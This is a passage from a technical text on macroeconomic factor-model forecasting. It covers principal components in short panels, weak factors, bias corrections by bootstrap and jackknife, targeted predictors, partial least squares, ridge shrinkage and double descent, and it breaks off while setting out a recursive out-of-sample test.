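A loading is a regression coefficient estimated from T observations. With 40 quarters, the loading of 0.45 in the example above has a standard error of √(0.8/40) = 0.14. Adding series does not make the existing loadings more precise, because each new series adds its own loading to estimate.

With very many series, principal components can still recover the factor from a few periods if the idiosyncratic components are uncorrelated over time and have the same average variance in every period. As N grows, the entry for periods s and t in the algorithm's T × T matrix, divided by N, approaches λ²F(s)F(t) plus the average product of the idiosyncratic components in those two periods. Under these conditions, the idiosyncratic components add the same constant to every diagonal entry and nothing elsewhere. This raises every eigenvalue equally and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged,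 so the first eigenvector is still proportional to the factor.

Gregory Connor and Robert Korajczyk used this result for asset returns in 1986. Jushan Bai showed in 2003 that the two conditions are also necessary when T is fixed. If the noise is persistent, or its variance changes over time, adding more series does not make the estimated factors converge to the true ones.

A single crisis quarter can violate the second condition. With 40 quarters and a squared loading of 0.2, the factor contributes an eigenvalue of about 0.2 × 40 = 8 to the matrix. Suppose the idiosyncratic variance is 0.8 in every quarter except one, when it is 8.8. That quarter also adds an eigenvalue of 8, so principal components cannot separate the factor from a series that is zero in every other quarter. With 400 quarters, the factor's eigenvalue would be 80, and the crisis would barely affect the estimate.

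Persistent idiosyncratic components cause a similar problem. If their autocorrelation is 0.8, their strongest common pattern over 40 quarters is a slow swing with an eigenvalue of about 6.6, not far below the factor's eigenvalue of 8. The first principal component will partly follow that swing, which is a milder version of the spurious factors that random walks produce. With an autocorrelation of 0.3, which is more typical of growth rates, the pattern's eigenvalue is below 1.5.

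### Inflated eigenvalues

Short samples also make factors look stronger than they are, even when the noise is independent over time and across series. In a standardised panel of pure noise every true eigenvalue is 1. The largest sample eigenvalue is close to

(1 + √(N/T))².

The first principal component is the weighted average of the series that varied most in the sample. With few periods, some weighted average of 120 unrelated series will have varied a lot by chance. With 40 quarters, the largest eigenvalue of their sample correlation matrix is about 7.5, so the first component appears to explain 6% of the variance when its true share is 0.8%. With 600 months, the eigenvalue is about 2.1, and the apparent share is just under 2%.

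Short samples also inflate the eigenvalues of real factors, and proportionally much more for weak factors than for strong ones. If the factor in the running example moves all 120 series, its true eigenvalue is 24.8, and the sample eigenvalue with 40 quarters will be around 27.3. If it moves only 12 of them, and the other series contain only noise with the same variance of 0.8, the true eigenvalue is 3.2 and the sample eigenvalue is about 6.4, twice as large. This is barely above 6.0, the largest eigenvalue that noise alone would produce, so a scree plot would give little sign that the factor is real.

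More periods would fix this distortion, but correlation among the idiosyncratic components adds a second one, which remains even when the covariances are known exactly. Kim and Lee point out that the leading eigenvectors of the true covariance matrix may then not line up exactly with the loadings. The mismatch is small when the factors are strong relative to the noise.

### Weak factors

These problems combine when a factor is weak. Fewer series carry its signal, so averaging removes less noise, and the loadings used to identify those series are poorly estimated.

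Let S be the sum of a factor's squared loadings divided by the idiosyncratic variance, which is 1/s² when all loadings are equal. For one factor and independent noise, random matrix theory gives the approximate squared correlation between the true factor and its principal components estimate:

(S² − N/T) / (S × (S + 1)).

If S² is smaller than N/T, the squared correlation is zero. The table applies the formula to a panel of 120 series in which the factor has a squared loading of 0.2 on some series and zero on the rest. The "loadings known" column shows how well the forecaster could do with the ideal weights.

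| Series the factor moves | S | Loadings known | 600 months | 40 quarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | 30 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0 |

The squared correlation is also the share of the factor's predictive power that the estimate retains. With only 40 quarters of data, the estimate retains almost all the predictive power of a factor that moves every series. It loses half if the factor moves 12 series and all of it if the factor moves six, although a forecaster who knew which six could track the factor moderately well by averaging them. This loss matters if the target depends on, say, a credit factor that affects only a few series in the panel.

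Onatski studied this case in 2012 by letting the panel grow while each factor's strength stayed limited. He found that principal components fail to converge to the true factors even when N and T are both large. Bai and Ng's 2023 paper covers a middle case, where a factor's eigenvalue grows in proportion to N^α, with α between 0 and 1. A factor that moves a fixed share of all series has α = 1, and one that moves about √N of them has α = 0.5. Principal components still converge, but more slowly and under extra conditions on the sample size.

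Jiang, Uematsu and Yamagata (2024), in *Bias Correction in Factor-Augmented Regression Models with Weak Factors*, extended the bias formulas to factors of different strengths, measured by α. Their theory requires α to exceed 0.5 for the weakest factor, and N^(1−α) to be small relative to √T. The second condition is harder to meet in short panels. With 120 series and 40 quarters, the ratio of N^(1−α) to √T is 0.41 when α is 0.8 and 1.07 when α is 0.6. With 600 months, the ratios are 0.11 and 0.28. The formulas may therefore be unreliable for a weak factor in a panel of 40 quarters. Where they apply, weaker factors have larger biases, because the relevant ratio is at least √T/N^α instead of √T/N.

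Weak loadings also limit the information in the panel and can make it harder to tell whether factor forecasts are more accurate than simpler ones, as Margaritella and Stauskas (2024) note in *New Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy for Factor-Augmented Regressions with Weaker Loadings*.

### Bias in the autoregression

The benchmark autoregression is also biased in short samples. With a constant and one lag, its estimated coefficient falls short of the true value φ by about (1 + 3φ)/T on average, where T is the number of observations. The forecaster has to estimate the mean from the same short sample, and the sample mean is pulled toward the observed values, so deviations from it seem to fade faster than they do. For φ = 0.8 and 40 quarters, the shortfall is about 0.085, which lowers the average estimate to about 0.72. With 600 months, the shortfall is less than 0.006.

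The resulting forecasts return to the mean too quickly. If growth is now two percentage points above its mean, the correct forecast for four quarters ahead is 0.8 points above the mean, but iterating a coefficient of 0.72 gives 0.5 points. One quarter ahead, the bias adds about 2% to the forecast error variance, nearly as much as the 2.5% that estimating one coefficient adds under the k/T rule.

The factor equation usually includes lags of the target too, so both models have some of this bias. But when the target is persistent and T is small, part of a factor model's apparent gain may come from a poorly estimated benchmark.

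Iterated factor forecasts also need an autoregression for the factor itself, and noise in the factor estimate lowers its measured persistence. With 20 series and noise that is uncorrelated over time, a factor with a true autocorrelation of 0.8 would have a measured autocorrelation of 0.8/1.2 = 0.67 even in a long sample, and short-sample bias would lower it further. The Kalman filter can reduce the bias from noise because it models the noise separately from the factor.

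### Analytical correction

Sydney Ludvigson and Serena Ng proposed a correction for errors-in-variables bias in 2011. The forecaster estimates the bias from a formula and subtracts it:

1. Estimate the factors, the loadings and the forecasting equation in the usual way.
2. Use the panel's residuals to estimate how much noise the factor estimates contain.
3. Put this noise variance and the estimated coefficients into the bias formula.
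4. Subtract the result from the estimated coefficients.

With one factor that is uncorrelated with the other predictors, the conventional formula gives a bias of −2s²γ. If s² is 0.05 and the estimated coefficient is 0.50, the estimated bias is −0.05 and the corrected coefficient is 0.55.

The 2 in this formula comes from how the true coefficient is defined. For a factor simply rescaled to a variance of 1, the bias would be only about −s²γ/2. But factors are identified only up to rotation, so the estimates have to be compared with a particular version of the true factors, and the conventional version depends on the noise in the data. Jiang and colleagues simulated panels of 50 series and 50 periods in which both factors had a coefficient of exactly 1. The conventional "true" coefficients averaged 1.27 and 1.07. Under another common definition, they averaged 0.94 and 0.99.

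A researcher asking whether the second factor matters presumably wants an answer that doesn't depend on the noise in one panel, so Jiang and colleagues recommend a fixed definition based only on the true factors and loadings. At first they could not find a usable formula for the bias under this definition. Jiang and Yamagata (2025), in *Bootstrap inference in factor-augmented regressions with weak factors*, cite a later one, but it depends on the gaps between eigenvalues and becomes unstable when two factors are about equally strong.

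Step 2 is difficult when the idiosyncratic components are correlated across series. Using all the covariances between residuals always gives a noise estimate of exactly zero, because the residuals from principal components, weighted by the loadings, add up to zero in every period. Thresholding avoids this by keeping the variances and the large covariances and setting the small covariances to zero. It works if most pairs of series really are uncorrelated once the factors are removed.

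### Bootstrap correction

The bootstrap estimates the bias by repeating the whole procedure on artificial data for which the true answer is known. Gonçalves and Perron's version, the wild bootstrap, has these steps:

1. Estimate the factors, loadings and forecasting equation, and keep both sets of residuals.
2. Build an artificial panel by adding noise to the estimated common components. The noise for each series and period is the original residual times a random number with mean 0 and variance 1.
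3. Build an artificial target in the same way, from the fitted values and residuals of the forecasting equation.
4. Estimate the factors again from the artificial panel, and regress the artificial target on them and the original own lags or other predictors.
5. Match the signs and rotation of the new factors to the original ones, and record the coefficients.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 several hundred times.

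In the artificial data, the original estimates are the true values. If the original coefficient is 0.50 and the estimates from the artificial data average 0.44, the procedure underestimates the coefficient by 0.06 on average, so the corrected coefficient is 0.56. The spread of the artificial estimates also provides a confidence interval without assuming that the estimates are normally distributed.

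Step 4 is essential because a bootstrap that reuses the original factors has no factor noise and so cannot detect the bias. Resampling whole periods of residuals also fails, although several applied studies had used this method to preserve the correlation between series. The weighted residuals sum to zero in every original period, so they also sum to zero in every resampled period, and the estimated bias is again approximately zero.

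The wild bootstrap draws a separate random number for each series, which destroys any correlation between their noise terms. Gonçalves and Perron therefore replaced the noise in step 2 with random draws that have the thresholded covariances. For forecasts more than one period ahead, the errors in the forecasting equation overlap, so the random numbers in step 3 have to preserve the errors' correlation over time. *Bootstrap inference in regressions with estimated factors and serial correlation* proposes two ways to do this. In simulations with errors correlated over time, both gave more accurate confidence intervals than the ordinary wild bootstrap.

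Jiang and Yamagata changed step 5. They calculate the true coefficient for each artificial panel's own rotation and compare the estimate with that, instead of rotating the artificial coefficients back to the original ones. This avoids the extra randomness of an estimated rotation, and in their simulations it generally reduced the remaining bias.

### Split-panel jackknife

Jiang and colleagues' jackknife needs no formula for the bias and no model of the noise. It relies on the fact that halving the number of series doubles the bias when the factors are strong:

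1. Estimate the coefficients with all the series.
2. Split the series at random into two halves, keeping every period in both.
3. Estimate the factors and the forecasting equation separately for each half, matching the order and signs of the factors to those from the full panel.
4. Average the two sets of coefficients.
5. Repeat the split many times (they used 100) and average again.
6. Double the full-panel coefficients and subtract this average.

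In the running example, the true coefficient on a factor rescaled to unit variance is 1, but the estimate shrinks to 0.953 with 40 series and 0.913 with 20. The jackknife gives 2 × 0.953 − 0.913 = 0.993, which removes most of the bias.

The jackknife removes less of the bias when the factors are weak. If every factor has α = 0.8, halving the number of series multiplies the bias by 2^0.8 = 1.74 instead of 2, so 26% of the original bias remains after the correction. The half-panels also need enough series for their factors to be recognisable, which is doubtful if the full panel has only 20. Because both halves keep all T periods, the jackknife doesn't correct problems caused by a short history.

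### How well the corrections work

Gonçalves and Perron tested the methods with one factor and idiosyncratic components that were correlated across series. The table shows how often a 95% confidence interval for the factor's coefficient contained the true value, with 50 series and 50 periods:

| Method | Coverage |
| --- | --- |
| No correction | 70.5% |
| Analytical, with thresholded covariances | 77.9% |
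| Analytical, with Bai and Ng's noise estimator | 79.8% |
| Bootstrap, with thresholded covariances | 87.9% |

The bootstrap was the best method but still missed the true value about 12% of the time instead of 5%. Bai and Ng's estimator uses only some of the series, so its result depends on their order in the panel, and it became much less effective when Gonçalves and Perron shuffled them. More series reduced the bias, while more periods hardly changed it. In their earlier simulations, where the noise was independent across series and the regression error had constant variance, the wild bootstrap was quite accurate with 100 or more series.

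Jiang and colleagues used two factors and one observed predictor, with panels of 50 × 50, 100 × 100 and 200 × 200. The jackknife removed most of the bias in the second factor's coefficient, at the cost of somewhat more variable estimates when the factors were weak and the panel small. The next table comes from a harder design, with 100 series, 100 periods, α of 0.8 and 0.6, and an observed predictor correlated with the factors. It shows how often a 5% test wrongly rejected a true coefficient of zero:

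| Correction | Second factor | Observed predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Jackknife | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Analytical, conventional definition | 10.0% | 5.2% |
| Analytical, alternative definition | 6.4% | 5.2% |

All three corrections helped with the observed predictor, but none improved the test on the factor, and the conventional correction made it considerably worse. This is because a coefficient of zero leaves little bias to remove, while the correction still adds noise. If none of the factors has predictive power, the uncorrected estimates have no bias, so a joint test of all the factors needs no correction.

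None of these simulations had fewer than 50 periods, so they give no direct evidence about panels of 30 or 40 quarters.

### Two applications

Gonçalves and Perron's forecasts of American inflation show how large the bias can be in a panel with few series. They used factors from the prices of 21 commodities and from their convenience yields, which measure the benefit of holding a commodity now instead of a contract for later delivery. For data from 1983 to July 2008, the coefficient on the second convenience-yield factor was −0.067. The usual 90% interval ran from −0.12 to −0.02, while the bootstrap interval ran from −0.27 to −0.06. The uncorrected estimate is almost at the edge of the bootstrap interval, which suggests that noise had pulled the estimate well toward zero.

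Jiang and colleagues' application to bond returns has far more series. They predicted the return on a two-year bond over the following 12 months, in excess of a safe one-year return, using monthly data from 1982 to 2002. The predictors were three factors from 131 macroeconomic series and a known predictor built from forward interest rates. The t-statistics are in brackets:

| | First factor | Second factor | Third factor | Forward-rate predictor | R² |
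| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected | 0.47 (3.24) | 0.13 (0.92) | −0.01 (−0.21) | 0.36 (3.15) | 0.14 |
| Jackknife | 0.49 (3.33) | 0.19 (1.29) | 0.01 (0.15) | 0.36 (3.18) | 0.14 |

The second factor's coefficient rose by almost half but remained insignificant. Jiang and colleagues emphasise a test of whether the first two factors are equally important. The test rejects equality at the 10% level with the uncorrected estimates (t = 1.75) but not with the jackknife estimates (t = 1.55). The change is small, as expected when √T/N is only 0.12, and the 10% threshold is arbitrary.

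In a separate study of bond returns, Jiang and Yamagata found another reason to be cautious about individual coefficients. When two eigenvalues are close, the data may determine the two factors jointly quite well but cannot separate them. Before 2004 this made the coefficient on the fourth factor unreliable. After 2004 the second factor was significant by the usual normal approximation but only marginally so by the bootstrap. In their simulations, close eigenvalues caused errors in tests of a fixed coefficient, but these errors shrank quickly as T increased, so the problem mostly affects short samples.

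### Better forecasts or better inference

Correcting errors-in-variables bias generally does not improve forecasts. The forecaster has only the noisy factor to work with, and a noisy predictor deserves a smaller coefficient than the true factor would. If b is the coefficient on the estimate, before rescaling, and the sample is long enough to ignore other estimation error, the expected squared forecast error is

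σ² + (γ − b)² + b² × s².

The second term is the error from shrinking the coefficient, and the third is the error from passing the noise on to the forecast. Their sum is smallest at b = γ/(1 + s²), which least squares approaches without any correction. With σ² and γ both equal to 1 and 20 series, the expected squared error is 1.167 with the shrunken coefficient and 1.200 with the true one, so a perfect correction would increase the error by 3%. With 120 series, the increase would be only 0.1%.

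The evidence fits this argument. In the bond application, R² stayed at 0.14 after every correction. It could not have risen, because least squares already gives the best fit within the sample. Jiang and Yamagata's new bootstrap reduced the bias in the coefficients but barely changed their root mean squared error.

The shrunken coefficient is slightly too large when the latest factor estimate is noisier than the historical ones, as it is at the ragged edge. In the earlier example, with only 30 of 120 series available, the ideal coefficient falls from 0.97γ to 0.88γ. The forecaster should shrink the coefficient further, whereas a bias correction would raise it.

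Forecast intervals, however, depend on an accurate account of the uncertainty. According to *Bootstrap prediction intervals for factor models*, the bootstrap has an advantage in panels with few series partly because it reduces the bias in the coefficients.

Correcting the autoregressive bias can improve forecasts, because the target's own past is observed without factor noise and there is no reason to shrink its coefficient by the amount of this bias. The simplest correction adds (1 + 3φ)/T to the estimated coefficient, using the estimate for φ. This also makes the coefficient more variable, so it helps only when the bias is large. With 40 quarters and a true coefficient of 0.8, the usual approximations imply that the correction lowers the mean squared error of the coefficient from about 0.016 to 0.010. With a true coefficient of 0.3, it raises the error slightly, from 0.025 to 0.026. A forecaster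 with a short sample might therefore correct an autoregression for unemployment or interest rates in levels, but should probably not correct one for output growth.

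## Letting the target choose the weights, or shrinking them

Principal components analysis uses only the predictors to build factors, so a forecaster who keeps the largest components may drop the one that predicts the target. Accurate coefficients on the remaining components don't make up for that omission. Some methods address this by using the target to build the factors, while others keep every component and shrink the coefficients on the smaller ones.

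### A useful factor with little variance

Suppose a panel has 100 standardised series. A general activity factor accounts for half the variance of 80 of them, and an unrelated credit factor accounts for half the variance of the other 20. The first principal component follows activity and explains about 40% of the panel's variance, while the second follows credit and explains about 10%. Of the two factors, only credit is related to the target, and it accounts for 30% of the target's variance. A forecaster who keeps one component therefore gains nothing from the panel. Keeping two fixes this, but in a real panel the useful component could be the eighth, and eight components are too many to keep in a short sample.

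Statisticians have argued since the 1960s about how often this happens. *On the Selection of Common Factors for Macroeconomic Forecasting* (Giovannelli and Proietti, 2014) explains that critics see no logical reason why the target should depend on the largest components, or why output and inflation should depend on the same ones. Defenders reply that the largest components capture the main dimensions of the economy. The algebra partly supports the defenders. If the target depends on the individual series, each component's contribution is proportional to its standard deviation, so dropping a small component usually harms the forecast less than dropping a large one.

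Giovannelli and Proietti tested this by letting the target choose among all the components of 121 quarterly American series. They forecast 1985 to 2010 using rolling windows of 100 quarters. If 100 useless components are each tested at the 5% level, about five will pass by luck, so Giovannelli and Proietti used Holm's procedure, which requires the most significant component to have a p-value below 5% divided by the number of tests. The table shows MSE relative to an autoregression. The factor equations here contain no lags of the target.

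| Target | First five components, 1 quarter | Selected components, 1 quarter | First five, 4 quarters | Selected, 4 quarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial production | 0.96 | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.05 |
| Payroll employment | 0.91 | 0.77 | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Consumer prices | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Real personal income | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
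| Gross national product | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.01 |

Selection improved the forecasts of employment and income but worsened those of unemployment and prices. For employment one quarter ahead, it helped by keeping only the first component and dropping the next four. Giovannelli and Proietti found that later components contributed significantly only for real personal income, so the critics' worry seems justified less often than one might expect, at least in American data.

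### Targeted predictors

Another approach is to choose the series before extracting the factors. Bai and Ng (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Time Series Using Targeted Predictors*, published in 2008, do it like this:

1. For each series, regress the target h periods ahead on a constant, four lags of the target and that series alone.
2. Keep the series if its t-statistic exceeds a threshold, such as 1.65 in absolute value.
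3. Extract principal components from the series that remain.
4. Put these components in the forecasting equation, using BIC to choose the factors and lags.

Boivin and Ng, by contrast, dropped series because they were correlated with one another, without considering the target. Step 1 needs to include the target's lags because a series is only worth keeping if it helps predict the target beyond what those lags already predict.

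Testing series one at a time can select 20 nearly identical interest rates. Bai and Ng therefore also tried the LASSO, a regression that minimises the sum of squared residuals plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients. The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The LASSO can select at most T series, and from a group of highly correlated series it tends to pick one more or less arbitrarily. The elastic net adds a penalty on the squared coefficients, which helps keep such groups together. Bai and Ng used these methods only to rank the series, and then extracted factors from the top-ranked ones, usually about 30 of 132. Similarly, Cubadda and Guardabascio, in *A Medium-N Approach to Macroeconomic Forecasting*, cite research suggesting that popular methods for large panels forecast best with 20 to 50 series.

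Targeting improved Bai and Ng's inflation forecasts at every horizon. Forecasts one month ahead needed the strictest screening. The selected series changed with the horizon and the period, but a few, notably housing starts and interest rates, had predictive power throughout.

### Partial least squares and the three-pass filter

Partial least squares gives each series a weight instead of accepting or rejecting it:

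1. Compute the covariance of each standardised series with the target h periods later.
2. Add up the series using these covariances as weights. The sum is the first component.
3. Regress the target and every series on this component, and keep the residuals.
4. Repeat the procedure on the residuals if another component is needed.

In the credit example, the 80 activity series have zero true covariance with the target, so with enough data the first component follows credit.

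*The three-pass regression filter* (Kelly and Pruitt, 2015) introduces a method that reaches a similar result with ordinary regressions. The first pass regresses each series on the target over time, which gives a slope for each series. For each period, the second pass regresses the values of all the series on those slopes, and the coefficient is the factor's value for that period. The third pass regresses the future target on the factor. Partial least squares is a special case of this method. Kelly and Pruitt prove that the forecast converges to the best possible one as N and T grow, and that the forecaster has to specify only how many factors matter for the target (one in the credit example), however many drive the panel.

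In short samples, these weights can be mostly noise. Suppose 120 series are unrelated to the target and to one another. Random matrix theory implies that their first partial least squares component will still appear to explain about N/(N + T) of the target's in-sample variance, which is 75% with 40 quarters and 17% with 600 months. The first principal component, which is computed without the target, would explain only about 2.5% with 40 quarters. Common factors in the panel reduce the problem but do not remove it. BIC does little to correct it, because it counts the component as a single coefficient even though 120 weights have already been fitted to the target.

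Fuentes, Poncela and Rodríguez (2012), in *Sparse Partial Least Squares in Time Series for Macroeconomic Forecasting*, compared these methods on 132 monthly American series. They added a sparse version of partial least squares, which sets small weights to zero. The table shows MSE relative to an autoregression with four lags, for forecasts of 1970 to 2003:

| Target | Months ahead | Principal components | Targeted predictors | Partial least squares | Sparse version |
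| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflation | 1 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Inflation | 6 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Inflation | 12 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Inflation | 24 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Industrial production | 12 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.67 |

Targeting reduced the MSE of the principal components forecast by 4% to 11%. Ordinary partial least squares did worse than principal components in four of the five rows, and the sparse version did better than the ordinary one in all five. Removing a weak predictor therefore seems to work better than giving it a small weight. The last two columns somewhat overstate forecast accuracy, because Fuentes and colleagues report results only for the number of components that turned out to forecast best.

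The target's own lags belong in the forecasting equation itself rather than in the panel. When Fuentes and colleagues added the lags to the panel as extra series, partial least squares gave them little weight among more than a hundred others, and the relative MSE for inflation rose to 1.37 one month ahead and 1.98 six months ahead.

The gains from targeting were not stable. For industrial production, it lowered the relative MSE from 0.25 to 0.20 in the 1970s but raised it from 1.06 to 1.33 in the 1990s. These forecasts used at least ten years of monthly data, so for very short samples the best evidence is still the Slovenian panel, where pre-selecting series helped with all three variables.

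### Scaled principal components and a four-step method

Dashan Huang and colleagues proposed scaled principal components in 2022. The forecaster regresses the target on each standardised series, multiplies the series by its slope and extracts principal components from the scaled panel. A series with no predictive power shrinks towards zero and cannot dominate the components. Unlike in partial least squares, the components still capture movement that the scaled series share, so a series whose slope is large by chance gets little weight unless others move with it.

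In the credit example, each credit series has a true slope of 0.39 and each activity series has a true slope of zero. With 40 quarters, however, the estimated slopes of the activity series are typically about 0.16 above or below zero. There are four times as many activity series as credit series, and the errors in their estimated slopes are correlated because the series share a factor. By a rough calculation, activity still dominates the first component in about one sample in six. With 400 quarters, this would almost never happen.

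Tu and Gao (2025), in *A Supervised Screening and Regularized Factor-Based Method for Time Series Forecasting*, combine several of these ideas:

1. Keep the series most strongly correlated with the future target.
2. Multiply each one by its slope, as in scaled principal components.
3. Extract principal components.
4. Use the LASSO to choose among the components in the forecasting equation.

A dynamic version replaces each series with the combination of its current and past values that best predicts the target. A hybrid version applies the LASSO to both sets of components.

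It is hard to choose how many series to keep. Tu and Gao simulated 500 series over 100 periods, with four factors, one of them irrelevant to the target. When all the factors were strong, keeping 10% of the series worked best, with an RMSE of 0.91, compared with 0.94 for scaled and 1.09 for ordinary principal components. When the irrelevant factor was strong and the others weak, keeping 75% worked best, and the method only matched scaled principal components, at 0.93. In that case, the procedure identified the right factors in 32% of samples when it kept half the series, but in only 12% when it kept a fifth. These RMSEs are for the threshold that performed best in each simulation. In practice, Tu and Gao choose the threshold by cross-validation, which is unreliable with few observations.

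Their test on real data used 54 monthly Chinese series, with 200 months for training and forecasts from July 2013 to December 2019. The table shows RMSE for changes in consumer and producer prices:

| Method | Consumer prices, 1 month | Consumer prices, 3 months | Producer prices, 1 month | Producer prices, 3 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principal components | 0.762 | 0.763 | 0.566 | 0.819 |
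| Partial least squares | 0.757 | 0.837 | 0.547 | 0.812 |
| Scaled principal components | 0.755 | 0.820 | 0.533 | 0.813 |
| LASSO on the series | 0.735 | 0.777 | 0.544 | 0.797 |
| Four-step method, hybrid | 0.687 | 0.772 | 0.514 | 0.781 |

The hybrid reduced the error by about 10% one month ahead but did slightly worse than ordinary principal components for consumer prices three months ahead. Some of the one-month gain for consumer prices comes from the number of factors. When both methods used ten, the hybrid's error was 6% lower than the 0.720 from ordinary components with the LASSO. The comparison doesn't include an autoregression, so it doesn't show whether any of these methods improved on the simplest forecast.

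### Shrinking instead of discarding

Principal components regression keeps some components whole and drops the rest. Ridge regression keeps them all but shrinks their coefficients by different amounts. It minimises the sum of squared residuals plus a penalty ν times the sum of the squared coefficients on the series. Both forecasts have the form

w(1) a(1) f(1) + w(2) a(2) f(2) + …,

where f(i) is the latest value of component i, a(i) is its least squares coefficient and w(i) is a weight. In principal components regression, the weight is 1 for the first r components and 0 for the others. In ridge regression it is

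w(i) = d(i) / (d(i) + ν/T),

where d(i) is the component's eigenvalue. The table applies both to the invented panel of 120 series and 40 quarters from the discussion of how many factors to keep, with ν/T set to 10:

| Component | Share of variance | Eigenvalue | Weight with three factors | Ridge weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 30% | 36.0 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Second | 12% | 14.4 | 1 | 0.59 |
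| Third | 8% | 9.6 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Fourth | 5% | 6.0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Fifth | 3.5% | 4.2 | 0 | 0.30 |
| A much later one | 1% | 1.2 | 0 | 0.11 |

The ridge forecast uses all 39 components, but its estimation error is only about as large as that of two coefficients estimated without shrinkage, because the error depends on the squares of the weights. If the fourth component matters, ridge keeps part of its signal. But ridge also shrinks the coefficient on the first component, which may already have been accurate.

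In Bayesian terms, ridge gives the most probable coefficients under a prior in which they are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. The penalty ν is the variance of the regression error divided by the variance of the prior. Replacing the normal prior with a double-exponential one, which puts more probability near zero and in the tails, gives the LASSO.

*Forecasting using a large number of predictors* (De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin, 2008) compared these methods with principal components on Stock and Watson's monthly American data. For a wide range of penalties, the ridge and LASSO forecasts were highly correlated with the principal components forecasts, had similar mean squared errors and did well in the same cases.

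The similarity follows from the factor structure. A few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, so ridge puts most of its weight on the components that the factor model would keep. The LASSO selects individual series instead, and when the series are highly correlated, a few well-chosen ones can approximate the factors. Small changes in the data may change which series it selects, so De Mol and colleagues warn against reading economic meaning into the selection. They also prove that ridge forecasts converge to the best possible forecast if the penalty rises with the number of series and most of the series are informative. When N is much larger than T, doubling the number of series roughly doubles every eigenvalue, so a fixed penalty would eventually shrink almost nothing as series are added.

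In 2012, Stock and Watson examined whether more flexible ways of shrinking the coefficients on principal components could beat a forecast from the first five components. Giovannelli and Proietti report that these methods generally could not. They suggest this is because the order of the components is informative, and a method that ignores it loses that information.

Newer methods try to shrink only the small coefficients. In *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions*, Cubadda, Margaritella and Prifti (2026) repeat the ridge regression many times, each time dividing the penalty on each coefficient by the square of its previous estimate. Small coefficients become exactly zero and large ones hardly shrink. On FRED-MD data, the method forecast US inflation particularly well one month ahead.

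### More predictors than observations

A regression's expected forecast error peaks when it has about as many predictors as observations, then falls again as the forecaster adds more predictors. This pattern is called double descent. With independent predictors, the smallest coefficients that fit the data perfectly still lose much of the signal. *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting* (Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo, 2026) shows that these coefficients can lose very little of the signal when the predictors share a few strong factors.

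In an example with 120 series and 40 quarters, a single factor explains a fifth of the variance of each series. The forecast depends on a 40 × 40 table that compares every pair of quarters, as in the principal components algorithm. The factor contributes an eigenvalue of 120 × 0.2 × 40 = 960 to this table, before any division by T. The idiosyncratic components add about 120 × 0.8 = 96 to each diagonal entry and much less elsewhere. A ridge penalty also adds a constant to the diagonal, so the perfect fit behaves roughly like a ridge regression on the factor and keeps 960/(960 + 96) = 91% of the factor's coefficient. It fits the noise in the target's past values with many small idiosyncratic movements, which largely cancel out in the next forecast.

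Carriero and colleagues call the overfitting benign if the forecast error falls to what it would be with the true coefficients. This requires far more series than periods, and idiosyncratic variances that don't differ too much. With 120 series and 40 quarters, the idiosyncratic part of the table is still uneven, and its eigenvalues range from about 0.2 to 2.5 times their average. With 12,000 series, they would range from about 0.9 to 1.1 times the average. Carriero and colleagues find that the American panels are too small for the theory to apply directly.

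Their solution is to create artificial series by copying the panel, keeping the estimated common components and adding new random noise to each copy. In a trial with 399 months of training data, the forecast error for inflation, income, industrial production and unemployment rose sharply as the number of coefficients approached 399, then fell as they added more copies. They prove that with infinitely many copies, the forecast becomes that of a ridge regression on the estimated factors, with a penalty equal to the total idiosyncratic variance. The forecaster can therefore run that regression directly, since the copies add no information and only create the penalty.

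They tested this ridge version against an ordinary factor model with the same factors and one lag of the target. The monthly test used FRED-MD with rolling windows of 120 months, and the quarterly test used FRED-QD with windows of 40 quarters and about 240 predictors. The forecasts run from 1969 to 2025 and cover nearly every series in each database.

| Data and horizon | Targets with a lower error than the factor model | Share of these gains significant at 5% |
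| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly, 1 month | 92% | 34% |
| Monthly, 6 months | 99% | 54% |
| Monthly, 12 months | 99% | 50% |
| Quarterly, 1 quarter | 96% | 9% |
| Quarterly, 8 quarters | 96% | 30% |

The gains were widespread but small. RMSE fell by an average of 1% one month ahead and 5% one quarter ahead, with larger gains for more persistent targets. The benchmark was a factor model, so these figures don't show how often the method would beat an autoregression. Carriero and colleagues also didn't test a perfect fit to the original series in these rolling forecasts. The results are better evidence for shrinking the coefficients on the factors, which should help more with 40 observations than with 120.

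Most of the quarterly gain is recent. The average improvement one quarter ahead was 0.7% in 1969–1989, 1.2% in 1989–2009 and 6.7% in 2009–2025. The last period includes the pandemic, when extreme factor values would have magnified any error in the unshrunk coefficients.

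## Testing a factor forecast against an autoregression

Most of the relative MSEs quoted so far come from simulated out-of-sample tests, in which the researcher makes a forecast for a past date using only the information available then and compares it with what happened. The gains are often only 5% or 10%, so a small mistake in the set-up can affect the result more than the factors do.

### The recursive procedure

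Suppose the panel covers 80 quarters and the researcher reserves the first 40 for the initial estimates. A fair test repeats the whole forecasting process at every date:

1. Take only the data available in quarter 40, which for simplicity include that quarter's own figures.
2. Screen outliers, fill gaps and standardise each series, using means and standard deviations from these 40 quarters.
3. Extract the factors and choose how many to keep.
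4. Choose the lags and estimate the forecasting equation. The last outcome it can use is quarter 40, so the last predictors come from quarter 40 − h.
5. Choose the lags of the autoregression and estimate it on the same outcomes.
6. Forecast quarter 40 + h with both models and store the squared errors.
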